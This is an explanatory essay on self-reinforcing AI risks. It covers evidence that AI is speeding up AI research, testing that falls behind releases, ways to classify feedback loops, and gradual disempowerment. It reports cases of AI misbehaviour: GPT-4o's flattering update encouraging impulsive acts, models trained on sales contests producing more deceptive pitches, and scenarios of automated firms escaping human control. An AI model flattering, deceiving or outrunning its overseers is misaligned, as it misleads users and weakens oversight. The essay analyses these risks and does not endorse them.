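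That doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR compares the models with people who are new to the project. The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

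Time horizons measure the loop's output, but they would also lengthen if developers bought more chips or found a better training method. Progress has sped up for such reasons before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI could do little research unaided. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

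Developers have measured the first step, from better AI to more research labour, in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI made them four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

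In a less subjective test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it for a faster version. In May 2025 Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In September, Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI has also written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

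METR came closest to measuring the whole feedback loop. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

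The link between the output and the loop depends on that guess, which outsiders can't check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR took no payment, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

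The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observing that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, after the company started training reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025. Each company has had one speedup of similar size, and Anthropic's may come from the same advance in training, made later. Progress looks roughly steady before and after each speedup, whereas a loop with *r* above 1 should make it keep accelerating.

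AI's contribution may be growing even if the pace of progress is steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. If Anthropic's jump came from a change in training, its pace should stay at about the new level over the next year or so. If AI research is compounding, the pace should rise again in that time without another such change.

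### Computing power and slow experiments

The main objection to predictions of an intelligence explosion is that AI research needs more than labour. Researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips, and some experiments take weeks no matter how many researchers there are.

Cotra calculates how much labour has to speed up for better software alone to double the overall pace of AI progress. Because progress also comes from more computing power, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to software research, so labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Allowing for the easy ideas already used up raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

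The same assumption would raise the threshold in the worked example. If computing power for experiments is fixed, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 1.41 (the square root of 2). With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 1.26 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, labour and experiments both double and the threshold returns to 1. This argument depends largely on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Davidson notes that some algorithms may work only at large scale, in which case researchers could not discover them without more chips.

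Estimates of how much the bottleneck limits AI progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour five times as fast would double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would require making labour about forty times as fast, roughly ten times the speed-up it observed. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, making labour ten times as fast would make progress 2.7 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

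METR's result counts against the most pessimistic view, in which progress can go no faster than its slowest input. Davidson argues that computing power cannot have been a hard limit if AI labour roughly doubled the pace while the growth of computing power did not speed up. This argument is much weaker if nostalgebraist is right about the cause. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still start to slow progress a little later, and always considered that the most plausible version of the objection.

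### Work that AI cannot yet do

Tasks that are hard to automate could also limit the speed-up. If AI did 90 per cent of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go ten times as fast. Further improvement in the automated part would not make it any faster.

The work that remains is mostly judgement, such as choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work in November, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

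This gap exists partly because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills may not have sped up as much.

Anthropic replies that breakthrough ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It chose 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. A second model, which could see how the work turned out, then compared the AI's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the AI's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic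 picked only moments when people had chosen badly, these results show that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters disagree about when AI will automate AI research and what will happen afterwards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so at least one well-informed forecast may have been too low.

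Progress may or may not accelerate once AI research is automated. Cotra calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the present speed-up compounds. Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence that full automation is near but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls for lack of chips, energy or good judgement, but thinks this unlikely.

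These forecasts are not independent, because most of the recent ones rely on data from Anthropic and several of the forecasters know one another's work well.

### When checking falls behind

Faster AI research could bring better medicines and safety methods sooner, but it becomes dangerous if checking AI systems and adapting society to them do not speed up as much. Amodei fears that recursive self-improvement could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Gan's race model includes a similar lag, with capability research speeding up as AI models improve while safety knowledge grows at a constant rate.

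Suppose a team needs three months to test a model. If a developer builds a new one every six months, the team can test them all. If the developer builds one every two months, the team can test only four of the six models built each year, and the backlog grows by two. But if the developer waits for every test, it can build only four models a year, and testing slows the loop. The danger therefore also depends on developers going ahead without waiting, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

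Some checks on AI models already take longer than the models take to improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, and at the current rate the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles in less time than that. Outside the AI companies, people could not patch serious software vulnerabilities as fast as Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found them, which was more than ten thousand within weeks.

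AI can speed up checking as well. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer reading every change to its code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. In another project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Automation has helped safety research most where people could already define success, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI designed on its own.

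## How to tell the mechanisms apart

A developer that releases models faster than anyone can test them may be racing rivals, checking its models laxly out of habit, and using AI to speed up its research, all at the same time. Telling these causes apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. For example, a law that slows every developer equally would ease the race, but it would not make a company's managers listen to their own testers.

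### What the published classifications sort

Most classifications of AI risk sort causes or harms rather than feedback loops. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by proximate cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The race and organisational categories roughly match competitive dynamics and organisational failure, and runaway optimisation appears under rogue AIs as "proxy gaming". Epistemic degradation has no category of its own. The paper places propaganda and the erosion of a shared reality under malicious use, which requires a malicious actor, but the bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiment grew without one. Some risks in these categories also need not involve a loop. Model theft, for example, is an organisational risk, but one theft does not have to lead to another.

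Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions modelled on the fault trees of safety engineers. If no unified group is accountable for the technology, the harm is a "diffusion of responsibility". Otherwise the category depends on what the creators expected and wanted:

- They did not expect a major effect on society ("bigger than expected").
- They expected a major effect but not a substantial risk ("worse than expected").
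- They foresaw the harm and went ahead without intending it ("willful indifference").
- They intended the harm, as criminals or as states.

Classifying harms by what the makers knew helps to assign blame, but it can put a single loop in two categories. If the makers of a predictive policing program did not foresee that patrols would distort its data, the harm is "worse than expected". Once they learn about the problem and keep selling the program, the harm becomes "willful indifference", although the loop still works the same way.

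*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies risks by cause and by subject. The causal classification records whether a person or an AI system causes a risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after release. The repository codes 1,480 of 1,725 risks from earlier publications this way. Feedback loops fit this classification poorly because they pass through both people and AI, and often through several releases. The subject classification has 24 subdomains. Most of these describe harms, such as discrimination or false information, but one, competitive dynamics, is a cause. Grey and Segerie sort risks by whether people, AI systems or their wider interactions bear the main responsibility, and point out that many of the documented risks fit no single category.

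In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes each risk on seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. One dimension separates linear risks from non-linear ones. Non-linear risks include both feedback loops and cascades, so this dimension can't be used to distinguish a harm that reinforces itself from one that only spreads.

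Pagan and colleagues do classify loops, according to which part of an automated decision process the decision changes:

- **Sampling:** the decision changes who takes part. If a voice assistant understands non-native speakers badly, they stop using it, and it then learns only from native speakers.
- **Individual:** the decision changes the person, as when recommended articles shift a reader's opinions.
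- **Feature:** the decision changes what the system can observe about the person. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, whether or not the borrower has become more reliable.
- **Model:** the decision determines which data the system learns from next, as with police patrols.
- **Outcome:** the decision changes the result it was meant to predict, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower default.

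Some of these loops also have an "adversarial" form, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. The five types covered every example in the 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, but all five run through an automated decision system. The scheme therefore leaves out loops in which two companies push each other to move faster or managers grow used to a fault.

### Three tests

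Critch and Russell argue that a classification of risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every risk but teach us nothing. The three tests below are a synthesis and do not appear in any of these papers. They are meant to identify where an intervention would work.

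1. **What builds up?** There should be a quantity that is larger after each trip round the loop. If there isn't, the harm may be serious, but it is not running away.
2. **Whose response closes the loop?** Somebody or something has to react to the change in a way that brings it back to where it started.
3. **Which single cut would stop it?** Imagine removing one link while everything else carries on. The right cut ends the growth, though it may not repair the damage already done.

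| Mechanism | What builds up | Whose response closes the loop | A cut that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Speed, at the expense of care | A rival's | A limit that binds all competitors, so that none has to answer another's haste |
| Organisational failure | Tolerated risk or neglected prevention | The organisation's own staff and managers | New safety evidence for every release, and protected time for prevention |
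| Epistemic degradation | Shared errors or lost variety | People and AI systems that learn from each other | Evidence from outside the loop, kept separate from what the loop produces |
| Runaway optimisation | The strength of the pursuit and its side effects | The system, or its next version, adapting to results it helped to produce | Stopping those results from shaping the next round |

Recursive self-improvement belongs in the last row. Capability builds up because each model's research helps make its successor more capable, and barring models from working on their successors would break the loop.

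The first test is rarely enough by itself. Suppose a developer shortens its safety testing from six weeks to four. If it did so because a rival had announced a release, the loop is competitive. If no rival had moved and it did so because five releases in a row had gone well, the loop is organisational. The quantity is the same in both cases, so only the second test can distinguish them.

The third test can have more than one answer. If a race and a habit of lax checking act on the same safety margin with loop gains of 0.6 each, their combined gain is 1.2 and the margin keeps shrinking. Removing either one lowers the gain to 0.6, and the margin settles. There would then be no point in asking which was the real cause, and it would make sense to remove whichever is easier to remove.

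### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

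OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update added a reward for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

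Every mechanism except competition seems to be present. The model pursued approval instead of usefulness, the company overrode a warning, and users may have come away with worse beliefs. On the first test, though, nothing had yet built up, since flattery rose in one update and OpenAI does not report that it had grown from version to version. The thumbs-up reward exposed a gap between approval and usefulness, as did the hearts from which Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. Runaway optimisation would have required another round, in which the flattering model changed what users rewarded and the next model learned from that. OpenAI hinted at this danger in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), when it admitted focusing on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT "evolve[s] over time".

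The organisational loop is also incomplete. Normalisation of deviance would mean that managers had learned from earlier successful releases to discount their testers, and there is no evidence of that. The failure was that two of OpenAI's safeguards shared a weakness. User approval helped to train the model and was also among the measures in the trial that cleared it for release, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. The testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave them less weight than the quantitative results.

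The third test has no certain answer, because OpenAI thinks several changes may have contributed to the flattery. Dropping the thumbs-up reward might only have reduced it. If OpenAI had heeded the testers, it would not have released the update to the public, whatever the cause. It has since promised to let testers' judgements block a release even when trial results look good, which is a balancing response to the failure. The incident is best described as a fixed gap that got past a weak check, and the company closed the gap within days.

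### Would a seller without a rival deceive?

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that training language models to compete for customers, voters or readers makes them less honest. For example, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. The paper describes this as a race to the bottom, which would make it a case of competitive dynamics.

In the sales experiment, a small language model wrote two pitches for the same product. Another model played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose a pitch. The first model then trained on the winning pitches. In one version, it also learned to predict what the customers had thought of the pitches. El and Zou ran the experiment with Llama and Qwen, and told both models to stay truthful.

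"Sales" are wins in a direct contest, and the trained Llama model beat its untrained self 56.3 per cent of the time, 6.3 points better than an even split. The 14.0 per cent is the relative increase in deceptive pitches, which rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of the total, or about three more per thousand. The two figures come from different versions of the training. The first gained 6.3 points in sales but increased deception by only 5.7 per cent, while the second gained 5.9 points and increased deception by 14.0 per cent. An AI judge checked the pitches three times. In two of the checks, the deceptive share was 2.54 per cent both before and after the second version of the training, so that version's whole increase comes from the remaining check.

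Some of the other results are larger but mixed. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the same training. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of by life story, populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. The gains in persuasion are better supported, since real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

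Even if the rise in deception is real, it does not depend on a rival, because both pitches in each training contest came from the same model. A monopolist that tested two drafts on its customers and kept the more popular one would get the same result. The customers' response rewards the deception, so the second test points to optimisation of a proxy. There was only one round of training, and the customers' tastes stayed the same, so this is another fixed gap and not yet a loop. Removing the rival would not close the gap, but rejecting every pitch that contradicts the product description might.

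Competition could still matter outside the experiment. A monopolist can survive missing a few sales, while a company that is losing customers to a dishonest rival may feel it has to train its model the same way. El and Zou add that the harm from deception usually falls on the public, so sellers have little reason to hold back. To find out how much a rival adds to deception, researchers could have two sellers retrain in turn against each other's latest pitches and compare them with a seller who retrains alone. If deception rose further in the pair, the difference would be the effect of competition.

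### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Critch and Russell put the temporary loss at over a trillion dollars and classify the crash as diffusion of responsibility, because many firms' trading programs jointly caused it. Those programs were simpler than today's AI, since they mostly followed fixed rules, but the crash is one of the few cases in which somebody stopped a fast automated loop while it was running.

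The trigger was a large sale of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the seller wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and used a program that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

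Under this rule, if each contract the program sells prompts *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, the program then sells 0.09*k* more, so the loop gain is 0.09*k*. When *k* is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the selling settles. When *k* is above about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and the selling keeps growing. This looks like runaway optimisation by a single program, which aimed for a share of a trading volume that its own sales helped to create.

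The third test, however, suggests that the seller's program alone cannot explain the collapse. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange automatically paused trading in E-minis for five seconds at 2.45 and 28 seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise, but the seller's program carried on until 2.51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, which leaves about 40,000 for the six minutes or so afterwards, so it sold more than twice as fast while the price recovered. The more important link was between the other programs, which sold or withdrew as the price fell, pushing it down further. FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, says the pause is meant to interrupt such a cascade by giving new buyers time to meet orders that a falling price has set off.

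This is only one event, and IFM notes that the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. The price might have started rising anyway. The market also stayed fragile, with far fewer orders waiting after the pause than before it, and individual shares had their own crisis at about the same time. Still, a five-second pause that left the original seller running is better evidence about the loop than most AI incidents provide.

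The crash fits none of the four rows neatly. Falling prices and the loss of buyers built up, and the programs whose response closed the loop belonged to different firms and shared no target. Nobody designed these programs as one system, and no single firm could have fixed the problem by choosing a better target, so "runaway optimisation by the market as a whole" does not quite fit either. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) treats such cases as a separate class of risk, which emerges from the interaction of AI agents and cannot be deduced from any one of them. In one of its scenarios, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid, and herding makes the market volatile. If AI agents come to do much of the world's trading, this class may deserve a fifth row.

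### When changing the actor changes nothing

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) raises a deeper problem for sorting harms by mechanism. Critch argues that some processes lead to the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It makes little difference who is in front, and if one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up.

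The post tells one story in several versions. In the first, companies automate their managers and then their engineers. In the second, the engineers go first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which bypassed them in the earlier versions. Each time, automated companies trade more and more with one another, people lose the ability to stop them, and the companies eventually use up the land, water and air that people need. Competition to produce faster drives every version. Someone who studied only the first might conclude that management software was the danger and regulate it, but the second could still happen.

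The objection is a good one against sorting by actor, but replacing an actor is different from cutting a link. Suppose that ten companies compete, and each speeds up by 0.15 units for every unit that a rival speeds up. If all ten speed up by one unit, each responds to its nine rivals by speeding up another 1.35 units, and the race escalates. Closing one company lowers that figure only to 1.2, and three would have to close before it fell below 1 and the race stopped escalating. But a rule that reduced every company's reaction from 0.15 to 0.10 would lower it to 0.9 with all ten still in business.

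Critch draws a similar conclusion and recommends looking for the "control loop" that keeps such a process going. In the story, that loop is competitive pressure, which Critch would reduce as well as making each AI system safer. tkgilbert, who helped develop the idea, says that roles and market structure explain these processes better than particular firms' choices do. The second test should therefore name a role, such as "a rival", not a company.

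Part of the objection still holds, because a cut may be less complete than it looks. In the third version of the story, some countries demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Others attract the companies' business with looser rules, so the strict countries relax their rules or fall behind. No country can stop this race between regulators alone. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if their warning systems detect an attack. Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not help if that person has orders to retaliate and the system raises a false alarm, so the cut has to be to the policy of answering threats with threats.

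These stories are invented, so they show that such a process is conceivable, not that real competition is so hard to stop. Some AI safety researchers also doubt that the companies in them could do so much harm if each company's AI faithfully served its owners, who would not want to run out of food or air. On that view, fixing the individual systems would be enough. How much individual actors matter also depends on how many there are. If only three companies compete, and each responds to each rival's escalation with 0.6 times as much of its own, the race escalates by a factor of 1.2 per round. If one company withdrew, the factor would halve to 0.6 and the race would die down.

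## How the loops strengthen one another

Two loops that would each settle on their own can keep growing when they feed each other. Suppose that each loop has a gain of 0.8, meaning that each round's change is 0.8 times the previous one. Separately, each loop settles at a total change of 5 times the original disturbance. Now suppose that in every round each loop also passes 0.3 of its change to the other. A disturbance of size 1 in the first loop becomes 0.8 there and 0.3 in the second, a combined change of 1.1. The combined change is 1.21 in the next round and 1.33 in the one after. The pair has a gain of 1.1, so the change grows every round.

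Someone watching only the first loop would probably think it was settling. The disturbance there shrinks to 0.8 and then 0.73, and does not exceed its original size until the eighth round, because the second loop builds up slowly.

Two loops whose own gains are below 1 can run away together only if each affects the other. If the first loop affects the second but nothing comes back, both settle, although the harm is larger than it would otherwise be (a total of 5 in the first loop and 7.5 in the second). With links in both directions, the pair runs away only if the product of the two links exceeds the product of the two gains' shortfalls from 1. Here the product of the links is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair runs away. Weakening just one link from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the product of the links to 0.03, and the pair would settle.

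A loop's effect on another can also return to it indirectly, through a third loop. Three loops in a ring, each with a gain of 0.8 and each passing 0.3 to the next, have a combined gain of 1.1, so they grow. If any one link is missing, they all settle. For real loops, we therefore need evidence both that one loop affects another and that the effect returns to the first.

### Three links and the evidence for them

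Racing between companies can add to production pressure inside them. The most direct evidence is that Anthropic cited competition when it loosened its safety commitments in February 2026. It is less clear whether production pressure speeds up the race in turn. A company that checks less can release sooner, which may hurry its rivals. But Repenning and Sterman found that companies that neglect prevention eventually produce less, and OpenAI delayed training after its own security failed. In those cases, the damage inside the company would slow the race, so production pressure would have a balancing effect on it.

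Poorer public knowledge could weaken regulation. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) describes how this might happen among officials and executives. They turn to AI for advice on problems too complex to work out themselves, and the same complexity keeps them from noticing the AI's mistakes. They come to trust it too much, see less reason for oversight, and use it more. Pilditch's argument is theoretical and predates today's much better models, although better advice also gives people less reason to check it.

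This link has some historical support, but it is the weakest of the three. The tobacco industry spent decades shaping both public attitudes and government policy, but it did so deliberately and without AI. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot hardly changed people's views.

Faster AI research leaves less time for checking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that automated research could advance faster than its safeguards, and the delay in publishing METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is one sign of this. Less checking speeds up research in turn only if developers go ahead without waiting for the checks.

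The three links could form part of a larger loop. If evaluators fall behind, the public and lawmakers know less about the newest models, so lawmakers pass weaker rules, which leave competing developers free to speed up research. Each step is plausible, but nobody has traced a change through the whole loop.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument about linked loops concerns the institutions that people would need to stop the others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to seize it. The argument has six premises:

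1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
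5. A failure in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law and the new law makes it wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

Companies need people as both workers and customers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

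Expectations about AI could start a reinforcing loop before AI can do the jobs people expect it to take. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, fewer students will train for it and employers will invest less in training them. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, but an idea that AI systems spread among themselves would not need healthy human followers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police and weapons would remove that worry.

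Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens receive extensive public services but have little say in government. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable but lack influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The Gulf states are better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

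Using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can put strain on the healthy one. For example, if AI took most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The remedy weakens the loop in the economy but strengthens the one in the state, so it helps only if the state remains accountable.

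*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of regaining it, so dependence on AI is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people's influence could decline, but their case that it could never recover is more speculative and relies heavily on AI making protest and revolt ineffective.

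### How small harms could lead to a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that may keep working well while people lose control of it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes sudden, worldwide destruction. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms make society less resilient until a shock causes it to collapse.

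Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

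Loop gain helps explain why a society might survive a shock at one time and not at another. Suppose a society can absorb total damage of 8 before it collapses. If its loops have a combined gain of 0.5, a shock of size 1 causes total damage of 2. If years of smaller harms have raised the gain to 0.9, the same shock causes total damage of 10. An accumulative catastrophe therefore does not require a runaway loop, because even when the gain is below 1, damage can pass the point of collapse before it levels off.

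Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that we don't know how different kinds of feedback loop interact.

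### Who would lose power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* may be wrong that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, points out that people will still own companies, land and shares after wages disappear. Unless AI systems acquire property, all income will go to human owners. Governments could also tax whatever AI earned. The likely outcome would be extreme inequality, with a few people holding most of the power.

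The same notes give reasons to doubt that those few would give up power. Perhaps dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would also see the loss of power coming. The guess in the notes is therefore that a world in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

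This objection is convincing about the few people at the top, but it gives wage earners little reassurance. It also assumes that competition leaves owners free to act on what they know. The notes describe a scenario with about twenty frontier developers, in which people who hand more decisions to AI get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, while cautious people become a shrinking minority. Owners would then lose control even though they kept their legal rights.

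Voters keep formal power too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment are political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but worry that they will matter less once politicians rely on AI to draft laws and officials cannot follow how other AI systems apply those laws.

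AI could also strengthen institutions. If every citizen had an AI adviser that represented their interests, citizens could examine complicated laws more closely than most can today. AI reliable enough to help with safety research could make its successors more reliable, and they could then do still better research, creating a beneficial reinforcing loop. AI's effect on institutions therefore depends partly on whether it is trustworthy and whom it serves.

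### Resistance as a balancing loop

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, their accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People who lose jobs or freedom are likely to organise, and countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. A widely believed warning may even prompt people to prevent the disaster it predicts.

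This criticism is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and asks when balancing feedback would stop containing the damage. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect AI to weaken it. Jedlička's own examples show that resistance is common, but they give less evidence that it works. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time because they often have before.

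The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide a more recent test. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in the result that bore most directly on AI, data centres lost 40 of 41 ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributed the votes, held across ten states, to worries about electricity bills, land use and local control.

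This is a balancing loop, since the growth of AI caused a reaction that may limit that growth. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned increase in US data centre capacity. The AI industry's campaign groups did badly, which suggests that money does not always buy political influence as easily as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

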